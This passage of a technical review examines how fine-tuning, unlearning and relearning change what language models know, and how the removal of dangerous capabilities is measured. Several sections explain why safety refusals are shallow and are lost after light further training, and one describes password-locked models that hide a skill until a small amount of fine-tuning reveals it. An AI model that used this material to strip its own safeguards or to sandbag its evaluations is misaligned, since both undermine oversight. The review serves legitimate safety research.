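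How much a margin protects a fact also depends on how strongly the fact responds to changes in the weights. Su and Zhang nudged the weights in eight directions and measured the effect on each margin. The predictions described earlier were based on these measurements. They worked for small changes (correlation 0.974 to 0.998) but failed to predict forgetting, partly because the effect of a nudge can grow or shrink as training continues.

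Su and Zhang calculate a limit, $R$, on how far this changing sensitivity could move a margin. Because $R$ differs between facts, a fact with a smaller margin can have a better guarantee of surviving. Suppose one fact is 2 units away from being forgotten and has an $R$ of 3. The change in sensitivity alone could use up the whole margin, so measurements from the start can't guarantee that the fact survives. If another fact is only 0.5 units away but has an $R$ of 0.2, at least 0.3 units remain to absorb the ordinary randomness of training.

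In every test run, the model retained all 1,436 facts whose $R$ was smaller than their distance from being forgotten. It also retained most of the others, but the risk of forgetting a fact rose with the ratio of $R$ to that distance. Of the facts whose $R$ was at least 16 times the distance, 63 percent were forgotten in at least one run.

When two training histories led to the same margins on the protected facts, further training still affected those facts differently (p = 0.00035), so something the margins don't capture also affects which facts survive. This result contradicts one of Su and Zhang's predictions and is directly relevant to the storage view. The number of forgetting events also varied with the random seed, from 0 to 233 with the same model and settings. All these results come from plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effects of nudges stopped scaling with their size after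 about ten steps.

### A formula for forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, give a formula that combines the margin with the overlap between old and new facts:

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j^2$$

Here $m$ is the old fact's margin before fine-tuning, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations, and $M$ is the number of new facts. The overlap $\rho_j$ measures how similar the model's representation of the old subject is to that of new subject $j$. The function $g$ is decreasing, so forgetting decreases with the margin and increases with overlap.

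In their derivation, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a single linear memory that links each subject to its answer. They prove that in this simplified model, if the learning rate is small and the representations stay fixed, training on "Bergadena is in Greece" (Bergadena is an invented city) also shifts the answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' representations. They also prove a limit on the random part of the combined shift from many new facts, but it relies on assumptions that don't hold in their own experiments, such as no two new facts sharing an answer.

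The final step is heuristic. Kaplan and colleagues treat the random shift as normally distributed to turn it into a probability, and the short formula above leaves out a systematic shift toward the new answers. Taken literally, the formula implies that a fact with twice the margin could withstand four times as many new facts with the same average overlap, but they use it only to predict which cases involve more forgetting.

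They tested the role of overlap by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model 10,000 invented places and the countries they belong to. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost on real facts it had known consistently.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
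|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the loss reached 39 points for name-like places and was at most 4 for random identifiers. The model started with the same confidence in the real facts each time, so confidence can't explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that interference from related knowledge matters separately from confidence.

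The training loss mattered too. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 8,000 real facts it hadn't known, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points from its peak. Adding a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The margin part of the formula has less support, because the experiments did not measure margins. The closest substitute is how consistently the model answered a question correctly across 20 prompts with different worked examples. Accuracy fell from about 93 to 80 percent on consistently known facts, a loss of about a seventh of the correct answers, and from 64 to 43 percent on partly known facts, a loss of about a third. Two larger models showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that the correct answer has a smaller margin over a rival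 answer when a fact is only partly known, though consistency across prompts is not the same as output confidence.

The results differed for facts that the model almost never got right. Its accuracy on them started at around 16 percent. Training on a mixture of known and new facts barely changed that, but training only on well-known facts cut it to 4 or 5 percent. The formula doesn't apply to these facts, because their margins were probably negative to begin with.

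### How far new text spreads

A model's probabilities before training can also help predict how much new text will affect its other answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts for *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 12 keywords in contexts ranging from ordinary to absurd. After training on a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe polluted water, sand and human skin.

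Sun and colleagues trained models on one text at a time and measured how much more likely the text's keyword became in response to other prompts on the same theme. The keyword's probability in the text before training best predicted this increase. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread to other answers, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models and appeared after only three exposures to a text.

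The pattern also appeared among the 110 texts that shared each keyword. These texts all used the same test prompts, so the keyword's starting probability in those prompts was the same. This comparison controls for the fact that a rare word has more room to become many times as likely, which could create such a pattern by itself.

To test whether low probability causes the spread, Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that had spread most and added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The spread fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama. Some of this drop could be due to chance, because they chose the most extreme texts, but two other ways of expanding the texts reduced the spread less. The explanations also changed the content of the texts, so the result is good but not conclusive evidence that low probability is the cause. Sun and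 colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

If the same pattern holds for knowledge editing, replacing a very confident answer should cause more collateral damage. When "Paris" has a probability of 0.999, every alternative starts at 0.001 or less, about the level at which the spread began. This damage may be avoidable, though. When the researchers discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight changes, the spread in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96 percent, and the model still learned the text.

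### Rare alternatives in reinforcement learning

To change a confident behavior, developers can train on examples of the behavior they want. This replacement objective gives a strong training signal even when the old behavior is nearly certain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so training can't reward an alternative that the model never produces.

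If an alternative has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Probability of the alternative | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |

When a model produces a behavior with probability 0.9, an alternative appears once every ten samples on average, compared with once every thousand at 0.999. The earlier two-answer example showed about the same hundredfold difference for gradient ascent, but the cause there was a small gradient rather than a lack of sampled alternatives.

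Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several responses to the same prompt and provides no learning signal if they all get the same reward. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both successes and failures as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a response succeeds. When success is rare, this chance is about $Gp$. Penalizing the old behavior doesn't help if every response in the group shows it, because they all get the same penalty.

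The sampling limit slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If each group of 64 has a 6 percent chance of including the alternative, a hundred groups will almost certainly include it at least once. Training on related prompts might also make the alternative more likely, but other updates could make it rarer in the meantime.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a training update draws on some correct responses but none of a rare correct kind. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, and 1 percent of all its responses are correct and use an unusual method. By the paper's formula, the chance that the model is updated without the unusual method being sampled is 49 percent for groups of 2 sampled responses, 92 percent for groups of 8, 73 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 256. The risk is highest for groups of intermediate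 size because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the unusual method.

When an update misses the rare method, it can shift probability from that method to the correct responses it did sample. In a simulation by Plyusov and colleagues, the total probability of correct answers rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few correct answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with groups of 8, giving less weight to problems the model already mostly solved. The trained model solved 70.3 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1 percent under ordinary GRPO.

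*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar pattern in real training. Correct solutions that started out likely became more likely, but unlikely ones tended to lose probability. Training also sometimes reinforced the model's most confident answer even when it was wrong. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that training can also make a very rare solution likely enough to start appearing. Plyusov and colleagues call it an open question how often reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do.

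These studies mostly concern math and reasoning problems, where correct solutions may be rare because the model cannot reliably produce them. A polite chatbot that almost never writes a rude reply may still be able to write one, so the sampling limit might be easier to overcome for behaviors like this. Developers can also train the model on examples of the rare behavior until it appears often enough to sample, and then switch to reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that such combinations typically work better than GRPO alone.

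### Why refusals are easy to lose

Refusals are the main counterexample to the idea that confident behaviors resist training. Chat models may refuse clearly harmful requests almost every time, yet a little further training can remove this behavior, and even training on harmless material can weaken it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to safety training that mainly changes how a reply begins.

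One study compared two chat models with the base models they came from. About 96 percent of the chat models' replies to harmful requests opened with the same few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". Each chat model and its base model assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a reply, but more similar ones to later tokens. The base models also became much safer when their replies started with a refusal. For the Llama 2 base model, the share of harmful replies fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to make it start one.

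A refusal can be nearly certain and still fragile because its high probability depends on a few opening tokens, and training toward a different reply produces the largest gradients where the model is most certain of the old one. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were largest at those opening tokens. They also found that safety training that reached further into the reply often made models more robust, as did limiting how much later training could change the opening. Developers can therefore make refusals more durable without first making them more confident.

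Qi and colleagues counted refusals instead of measuring their probability, and didn't compare refusal with less confident behaviors. But a model that nearly always refuses must give refusing a high probability, so the result shows that high confidence isn't enough to make a behavior hard to change. Confidence could still add some resistance when everything else is equal.

Researchers still use this explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow and proposes having the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in an opening phrase. However, "shallow" describes the outputs better than the internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, even deep into a response, models' activations still contained clear signs that the content was harmful,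 particularly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a broader explanation, called elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A model learns from far more text in its original training than in later safety training. They argue that further training tends to preserve what the model learned from the larger body of data and erase what it learned from the smaller one. On this account, a model could produce "Paris" and a refusal with the same output confidence, but lose the refusal much more easily because it was added after the original training.

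They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring more. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$, the corresponding relation is

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\,\Delta D_{KL}$$

where $F$ plays the part of the force, $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of the dataset, and $\Delta D_{KL}$ is how much further the model's distribution moves from that of the dataset. If the original training used a thousand times as much data as the safety training, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen roughly a thousand times as much. The theorem behind this treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, however, and real models learn from the datasets one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

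One of their experiments tests whether training backward is easier than training forward. They saved models at three points during fine-tuning and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier models on later models' responses (forward) and later models on earlier models' responses (backward). The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence that going back is easier, because the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the responses are, and the earlier models may have written more predictable text.

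In an experiment more relevant to confidence, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but became negative faster and ended up more negative than the others. The researchers found the same pattern for safe and unsafe responses. The change slowed once the models had moved most of the way back to their behavior before fine-tuning. The initial change was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

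If the models that had seen more positive reviews were also more confident in writing positively, this is the opposite of what the confidence view predicts. Starting higher could explain why those models dropped faster, but not why they ended up lower. A replacement objective also pushes harder on confident answers, but that doesn't explain the lower endpoint either, because in the two-answer example, an answer that starts out more probable falls faster at first but never drops below one that started lower. The models must have differed in some other way, possibly in elasticity. But Ji and colleagues scored the generated text instead of measuring output confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether two equally confident behaviors would be equally durable if one came from the original training and the other from fine-tuning.

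*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies this account to individual training examples, arguing that models revert mainly because of examples with large gradients, where their predictions differ most from the training target. If so, when a model is trained to answer a prompt it confidently refuses, its confidence may help remove the refusal by making the gradient larger.

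## Whether confident knowledge returns faster after unlearning

Relearning tests, which train a model further after unlearning, can show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. The training data may include some of the forgotten facts, related text or unrelated text.

A low output probability after unlearning doesn't show that an answer will be slow to return. Unlearning could cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.999 to 0.001, a drop of 13.8 in log-odds, by changing only the model's last layers, while earlier layers still connect France with its capital. Ordinary training can then reverse the change quickly, because it raises an answer's log-odds fastest when the answer's probability is low. In the earlier example with two answers, returning to even odds takes 4.0 units of time from a probability of 0.001 and 7.4 from one in a million, so making the answer a thousand times less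 likely less than doubles the time needed to restore it.

The three views make different predictions about which answers return fastest after unlearning. If strongly held knowledge resists change, the answers with the highest probability before unlearning should return fastest, even if unlearning lowered every answer to the same probability. On the storage view, the speed depends on what structure remains in the weights, so two answers that both had a probability of 0.999 before unlearning could return at very different speeds. If the training objective matters most, the speed should depend on how the method suppressed the answer, and a different loss could change which answers return first.

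No published study seems to have grouped a language model's facts by original confidence, training frequency or memorization and then measured how quickly each group returns after unlearning. Such a test would also have to account for unequal starting points. Krishnan and colleagues found that unlearning removes common facts less completely, so those facts would begin the relearning test with higher probabilities and could reach a threshold sooner for that reason alone.

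### The control that a relearning test needs

Some facts are easy for any model to learn. A model may need only a few training steps to learn a novelist's surname if it is common, and many more if it is unusual. How quickly a fact returns after unlearning therefore has to be compared with how quickly a model that never knew it learns it from the same training. This table uses invented step counts to show why.

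| Answer | Confidence before unlearning | Steps to return | Steps for a model that never knew it | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 0.999 | 10 | 12 | 17% |
| Unusual surname | 0.6 | 30 | 120 | 75% |

The confident answer appears to return three times as fast if the control is left out. The control shows that the unlearned model has almost no head start on the common surname but a large one on the unusual surname.

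Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran this kind of control on image classifiers. They retrained ten networks without one class of pictures, then trained these networks and several unlearned ones on five pictures of that class. They counted the epochs until each network recognized 90 percent of new pictures from the class. Among the unlearning methods, SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, and POUR-D changes the network's internal representations.

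| Method | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Networks unlearned with SSD and POUR-D had a head start in relearning the class over networks that had never seen it. We can infer little about memory from SCRUB's result, because a network that gave every picture the same label would also score 100 percent on one class and 0 on the rest. The class could return quickly even in networks that closely resembled a retrained one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between their representations of the forgotten pictures and a retrained network's was 0.63 for POUR-D and only 0.09 for Amnesiac, yet POUR-D's networks recovered the class and Amnesiac's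 didn't. With three runs per method, these comparisons are only suggestive.

A relearning procedure can also teach a model knowledge that it lacks. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied an existing procedure to classifiers that had never been trained on a particular class before. Their accuracy on that class rose from 0 to between 39 and 86 percent, depending on the class. Without this comparison, a reader might take an unlearned classifier's whole recovery as proof that unlearning had failed.

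Unlearning can also push a model's accuracy below the control's, as random relabeling did in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. In one case, accuracy on the least memorized images fell to 36.2 percent, compared with 73.6 percent after retraining. If further training raised that unlearned model to 74 percent, it would only match a model that had never seen the images.

### Typical and atypical examples

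*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test that sorts forgotten items. In the study, image classifiers unlearned sets of either 500 typical or 500 atypical pictures from CIFAR-10. After unlearning typical pictures, the classifiers behaved much like one retrained without those pictures, both before and after further training.

Several unlearning methods cut accuracy on forgotten, atypical images of airplanes to around 50 percent, about the same as retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100 percent for the unlearned classifiers but stayed at about 50 percent for the retrained one.

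Atypical pictures are usually the ones a network has to memorize, and Zhao and colleagues found that memorized images had lower average confidence during training. If that held here, the pictures learned less confidently showed the larger return relative to the control, the reverse of what the confidence view predicts. This is weak evidence against that view, because confidence during training isn't final output confidence. The larger return fits the storage view better, because something specific to the atypical pictures must have survived in the weights.

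Networks whose weights ended farther from the original after unlearning tended to resist relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design methods that push the weights away from their original values. These methods resisted relearning better than ones that act only on outputs or internal representations.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting in language models by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief further training restores nearly all the original performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a large gap remains. It is catastrophic if the model's retained abilities also collapse. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

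Their most striking case is Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used gradient ascent to process 100 removal requests in a row, covering computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to 0, but a short period of training on that set brought it back to 78.2 percent. Before this retraining, rephrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples and compression of the weights had left accuracy at 0.03 percent or less, so tests that never retrain the model would have suggested that the material was gone.

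However, much of what returned may not have been the forgotten material. In a slightly gentler run, accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, so relearning had to restore general abilities too. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with different kinds and amounts of text. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, with the amount of text given as a share of the forget set's size.

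| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten documents, so the recovery in the last column must come from something still in the weights. That could be memory of those documents or a general ability to predict abstracts and code. The score of a model retrained without the documents would help distinguish the two, but the comparison doesn't include that score.

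When Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, accuracy again fell to 0, but relearning raised it only to 2.1 percent. Both unlearned models had 0 accuracy before relearning, but their average activations had drifted by different amounts along the original model's two main directions of variation. The drift was 31.7 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. No single cutoff applies to every model, however. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a drift of 33.9, close to that of the recoverable Yi model, yet its accuracy was only 0.2 percent after relearning.

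Recovery also varied with the unlearning method. At the higher learning rate, RMU reduced accuracy on the forget set to 2.3 percent and UNDIAL reduced it to 7.9 percent, but relearning restored 45.5 and 61.3 percent, respectively. Gradient ascent at the same learning rate led to almost no recovery, which gives the objective view some support. But gradient ascent had also reduced measured accuracy on the retain set to zero, while RMU left 5.1 percent and UNDIAL 18.4 percent. General damage to the model could therefore explain the difference as well as the form of the loss could.

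*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same ambiguity when it tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little, so they would look robust if judged by a relearning score alone. Across the 11 versions, recovery correlated at 0.65 with the amount of internal change on the forgotten topic. Part of that correlation is almost automatic, because a model that unlearning barely changed has little to regain.

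Xu and colleagues came closest to irreversible unlearning with a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 55.9 percent on the retain set. Relearning on retained text then raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9 percent. They call this "seemingly" irreversible, and the qualifier is warranted because unlearning that withstands one kind and amount of further training may not withstand another. The relearning in this run used none of the forgotten text, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

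### Same outputs, different speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models with almost identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control model of the same design on the English alone, so it never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference between the two models' probabilities was close to zero.

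Judged by the model's outputs, this unlearning was nearly perfect. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, which they trained from random weights to reproduce the control's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control. An experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result.

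Output probabilities after unlearning therefore can't predict the speed of return. Probabilities from before unlearning still might, because the model that relearned fastest was the only one that had ever been good at Korean. To test that, researchers would need to compare several abilities that one model had to different degrees before unlearning.

The third model's results also suggest a remedy: distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned model it copied. The benefit was smaller where the unlearning had worked badly. For example, RMU left the arithmetic model with only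 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible on questions it is meant to forget.

Distilling into a fresh model costs nearly as much as training one, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the noise's scale. The weights are unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and entirely replaced by noise at $\alpha = 1$. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the model on the outputs it gave before the noise was added. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained only on filtered data, and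 producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much compute.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. With Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 percent, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 percent of the model's original training data.

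Both copies gave the same answers, so if only confidence mattered, it should have made no difference whether a copy started from old or random weights. The result strongly supports the idea that the remaining structure controls relearning, but it concerns whole abilities and doesn't show which individual facts would come back first.

### Sentence structure and shared topic

How quickly knowledge returns also depends on the text used for further training. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that unlearned names could return after training on related text that never contained them. In the Harry Potter experiment, for example, training on information about other characters could bring back "Hermione Granger". Researchers mostly concluded that the shared topic had triggered recall of the name.

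Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) argue that shared sentence structure does more than shared subject matter to bring back unlearned knowledge. They had Llama 2 7B unlearn ten invented authors from TOFU, then tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained questions with the same wording as the test but about different authors.

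Training on similarly worded questions brought back more names than training on questions about the same authors under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none of the names even after many training steps, while similarly worded questions restored them within a few. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors often included the missing name. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest, but training on similarly worded questions could restore them completely.

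One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to avoid answering questions of a certain form, and practice with that form removed the avoidance. The original facts would have stayed in place. This fits the earlier finding that refusal training left the biographies almost intact in small models. Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced how much of the knowledge later returned. It also sped up forgetting and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

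They also reexamined an earlier benchmark that had favored the topic explanation. The benchmark's more relevant training sets were larger, so models had trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage disappeared, and meaningless Latin filler restored Harry Potter answers about as well as text about the books did. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak.

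The same name, with the same original confidence, returned quickly after one kind of training and not at all after another, which complicates any ranking of facts by how fast they return. If a study's high-confidence facts happened to share a sentence pattern with the relearning text and its low-confidence facts didn't, confidence would seem to make facts return faster.

### Edits to the components that look up facts

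Edits may last longer if they change the place where a model retrieves a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this by training three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They compared two ways of choosing which components to train. Output tracing selects the components with the largest effect on the final answer. The other method selects the feed-forward layers that add the athlete's sport to the model's internal representation, before later components turn it into an answer.

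To test for relearning, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked it about the other half. Asking about different athletes reduces the risk that retraining simply teaches the model the answers again. As much as 63 percent of the original knowledge returned after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. The methods changed about the same number of parameters, so the size of the edit can't explain the gap.

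Measurements inside the models suggest why. After edits guided by output tracing, a simple classifier could still read the true sport from the early layers almost every time, even though the model answered incorrectly. Edits to the lookup layers left much less of the original answer there. This supports the storage view, because both sets of edits covered the same athletes and differed mainly in where they changed the model.

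The result comes from one task with only three possible sports, so guessing could explain some of the recovered answers. Guo and colleagues couldn't get a useful comparison from their other tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, for instance, retraining on half of those players taught the model to say "basketball" for the rest.

Their CounterFact experiment came close to testing whether confident knowledge returns faster. They used only facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.5, so they had measured confidence before editing. But retraining restored almost none of those facts, whichever components they had edited, so the experiment couldn't show whether confidence affects return. The invented biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used might work better. Researchers could record each answer's log-odds before unlearning it, and the models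 are small enough to train a control that has never read about some of the people.

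## What this means for removing dangerous capabilities

Most experiments so far concern answers of a few words, such as a capital city or an athlete's sport. Developers who want to make a model safer usually need to remove a broader ability, such as helping someone break into computer systems. No single output probability measures an ability like that, so findings about confident answers apply to it only indirectly.

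### How a capability differs from a fact

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes a piece of knowledge as fairly localized, and a capability as the result of combining many pieces, often from different fields. A model can lose some of the pieces and rebuild the capability from the rest. For example, a model that has unlearned certain software exploits might work them out again from basic programming concepts.

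Output confidence can describe how well a model knows each step of a task, but not how well it can complete the whole task. Suppose a model gets each of a task's ten steps right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It completes the task 90 percent of the time. If unlearning lowers every step to 0.9, the success rate falls to 35 percent, although each step would still look well known when tested separately. Lowering just one step to 0.01 would cut the success rate to about 1 percent, but a user who already knew that step could supply it and undo the effect.

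Many of the pieces that make up a dangerous capability are also needed for harmless work. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so unlearning one tends to damage the other. Barez and colleagues add that a model with no understanding of security flaws may fail to avoid them in its own code. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured the damage after removing hazardous biology knowledge from three current models. Biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the questions on a general knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the score.

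### Multiple-choice questions and repeated attempts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has been the standard indirect measure of hazardous capabilities since 2024. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The questions cover background knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

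A model can score well without that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions. They removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

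A low score can mislead too. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned the biology material with NPO and scored 26 percent. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. The model no longer handled the questions normally, so its score is weak evidence of what it knew. A model can also pick the wrong letter but give the right information in its explanation.

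Some researchers use continuous scores, which can show changes that accuracy misses. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) records the logit margin of the correct option as well as accuracy. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the log-probability of the correct answer's text, because small models often score near chance on accuracy. These scores are the closest equivalents to output confidence for a capability. But like true-or-false tests, they measure recognition, not the ability to produce an answer or use it in a task.

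Testing a model with repeated attempts is closer to real use than testing a single response. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample many responses to a question and score the most revealing one. The table shows the average of this score, from 0 to 1, for a small Llama model asked about the invented authors in TOFU.

| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
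| GradDiff | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearned models still leak what they seemed to forget. The last row weakens that conclusion, because a model retrained without the data to be forgotten also reached 0.62, presumably by guessing. With NPO, only the 0.13 gap above that retrained model is evidence of surviving knowledge. No retrained model exists for the WMDP questions, so it is harder to tell how much of a rise on them comes from lucky guesses.

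Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a capability is absent either. If a model fails 200 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). The result also applies only to the prompts the evaluator used.

### Skills that a model keeps but doesn't show

A model trained to refuse may give a dangerous answer almost no probability and still be able to produce it. The same is true of models treated with some methods described as unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting its activations while it ran, and its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. As with a steering vector, anyone with the weights could leave out the redirection and get the original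 model back.

Researchers have also trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password, then tried to bring out the hidden skill without the password. A small amount of further training has often been enough. Before that training, such a model may give the right answer a probability near zero without the password, even though it gives the same answer confidently with it.

A loss that acts directly on output confidence can also leave a skill in place. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary when it reads text on a forbidden subject. The 800-million-parameter model became much worse at predicting text on virology, cybersecurity and other chosen subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of such text reversed most of the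 effect.

### Related facts that the model is less sure of

As in the example of Harry Potter's school, someone may be able to infer a removed fact from others that the model still knows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with 200 real facts per model, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each fact, they collected related ones from a public database and asked the model whether each was true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities:

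$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

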